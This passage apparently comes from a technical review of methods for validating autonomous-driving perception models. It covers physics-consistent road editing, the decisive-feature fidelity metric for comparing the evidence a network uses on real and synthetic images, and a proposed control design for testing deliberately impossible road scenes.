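Their program starts from a 3D reconstruction of a recorded drive. It estimates the wheel torques that would have produced each vehicle's recorded motion, then applies the same torques on the edited road. A vehicle model looks up the height, slope and grip of the road under every wheel. The new motion is

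$$\tau_{\text{new}} = \tau_{\text{recorded}} \oplus \big[\Phi(x_0, U, R_{\text{edited}}) - \Phi(x_0, U, R_{\text{original}})\big]$$

where $\Phi$ is the simulated motion from starting state $x_0$ with controls $U$ on road $R$, and $\oplus$ adds the difference to the recorded motion. If the edit changes nothing, the two simulations cancel and the recorded motion comes back exactly. An image editor offers no such guarantee, since it may alter a photograph even when asked to leave it alone.

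The program also recalculates the paths of surrounding vehicles. When Chen and colleagues left those vehicles on their original paths in 18 recorded episodes, the peak error in the distance to the car ahead had a median of 1.52 metres for crests and 1.41 metres for dips. An error of that size could turn a near miss into a collision in a braking test.

On four hills and dips not used for tuning, the vehicle model's pitch differed from that of CarSim, a commercial simulator, by at most about 0.06 degrees (root-mean-square error). With KITTI's focal length, that moves the horizon by less than one pixel, which is accurate enough for the tilted-camera depth tests described earlier. The simulation keeps drivers' controls fixed, as if they would not react to the new road. It also covers only changes to the road, so it cannot supply the missing shadow of an inserted pedestrian.

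The same program could produce impossible scenes by leaving out one consequence at a time. For example, a tester could raise the road without raising the cars, or lift a car over a hump without tilting the camera behind it. The unedited scene, rendered by the same program, would be the natural control.

### Comparing the evidence behind an output

A steering network might give the same correct angle for a real street and its synthetic copy, but rely on the lane markings in one and an odd patch of sky in the other. In *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) measure this difference with a score called decisive-feature fidelity (DFF).

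For each image $x$, their method searches for a small change that would alter the output. It adjusts the pixels of a copy $x'$ to minimise

$$J = \big(s(x') - s_{\text{target}}\big)^2 + w\,\overline{|x' - x|} + \lambda\,\text{TV}(x')$$

Here $s$ summarises the output in one number, such as the steering value, and the target differs from the original output by 0.1. The second term keeps the change small, and the third penalises abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, which discourages speckle. The program keeps the attempt that altered the image least among those that achieve at least 80 percent of the target change.

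The size of the change at each pixel, averaged over the colour channels, forms a map $M$. It is large where the image contains evidence that would change the output. After averaging the maps over a coarse grid of $n$ cells, the score for a real image $x_r$ and its synthetic copy $x_s$ is

$$\text{DFF} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{p=1}^{n}\big(M(x_r)_p - M(x_s)_p\big)^2$$

In an invented example with four cells, the values are (0.4, 0.1, 0, 0) for the real image and (0.1, 0.1, 0, 0.3) for the copy. The DFF is $(0.09 + 0 + 0 + 0.09)/4 = 0.045$. Despite its name, a lower score means better fidelity. A second version of the measure averages the map over classes such as road and sky, which helps show where the evidence moved.

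The researchers trained ten diffusion-based generators to produce counterparts of KITTI images with the same geometry. They tested the generated images on three perception models: one that predicts steering, one that marks the drivable area and one that marks lane lines. For all three, visual similarity and agreement between outputs were at most weakly and inconsistently related to DFF. Choosing the generator with the most realistic images would therefore be a poor way to ensure that a model uses the same evidence as on real roads.

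A low correlation could also mean that DFF is mostly noise, so Safaei and colleagues built a case with a planted difference in the evidence. DFF detected the difference, but output agreement did not. The search for the smallest change depends on its settings, and scores for different perception models are not comparable. Using DFF as feedback to improve the generators gave no advantage on this benchmark.

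### Making impossible road scenes on purpose

These studies treat implausibility as a defect and filter it out, which fits the view that failures on impossible images are false alarms. None of them uses a diffusion editor to make impossible road scenes deliberately, and no other published study appears to either. The benchmarks that deliberately violate physics use renderers or general video instead of edited road photographs.

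The screening would have to change for such a test. Reviewers should rate an image of a floating car high for realism and low for physical plausibility, so a filter that requires at least 4 on both scales would remove the images the tester wants. Reviewers would also have to confirm that the car floats and that nothing else is wrong. An editing model trained on ordinary photographs might well put the car back on the road or draw a trailer under it.

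The test would need several edits of the same photograph, all made with the same tool:

| Edit | What it controls for |
|---|---|
| Remove the car and redraw it in the same place | Traces of the editor around the car |
| Redraw an equally large patch of empty road or wall | A reaction to invented pixels in general |
| Redraw the car elsewhere on the road, at the right size | A reaction to the new position in the image |
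| Redraw the car a metre above the road, with its shadow below | Nothing: this is the test image |

To compare the results, a tester could adapt the method that Manalu and colleagues used for edited text. They measured how far a change of meaning moved the planned path, then subtracted the effect of a paraphrase with the same meaning. For images, this would be

$$\Delta = D(a_{\text{floating}}, a) - D(a_{\text{redrawn}}, a)$$

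where $a$ is the plan for the original photograph and $D$ the distance between two plans. But subtraction can hide an effect. If the redrawn car moves the end of the path half a metre to the left and the floating car moves it half a metre to the right, $\Delta$ is zero although the two plans end a metre apart. It is safer to compare the plans for the floating and the redrawn car directly, over several random seeds.

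A second editor or a renderer should then produce the same violation, as in Esfahani and colleagues' intervention shift, because the driving model may react only to how one tool draws it. A DFF map could help find the cause by showing whether the decisive pixels lie in the gap under the car or along its outline.
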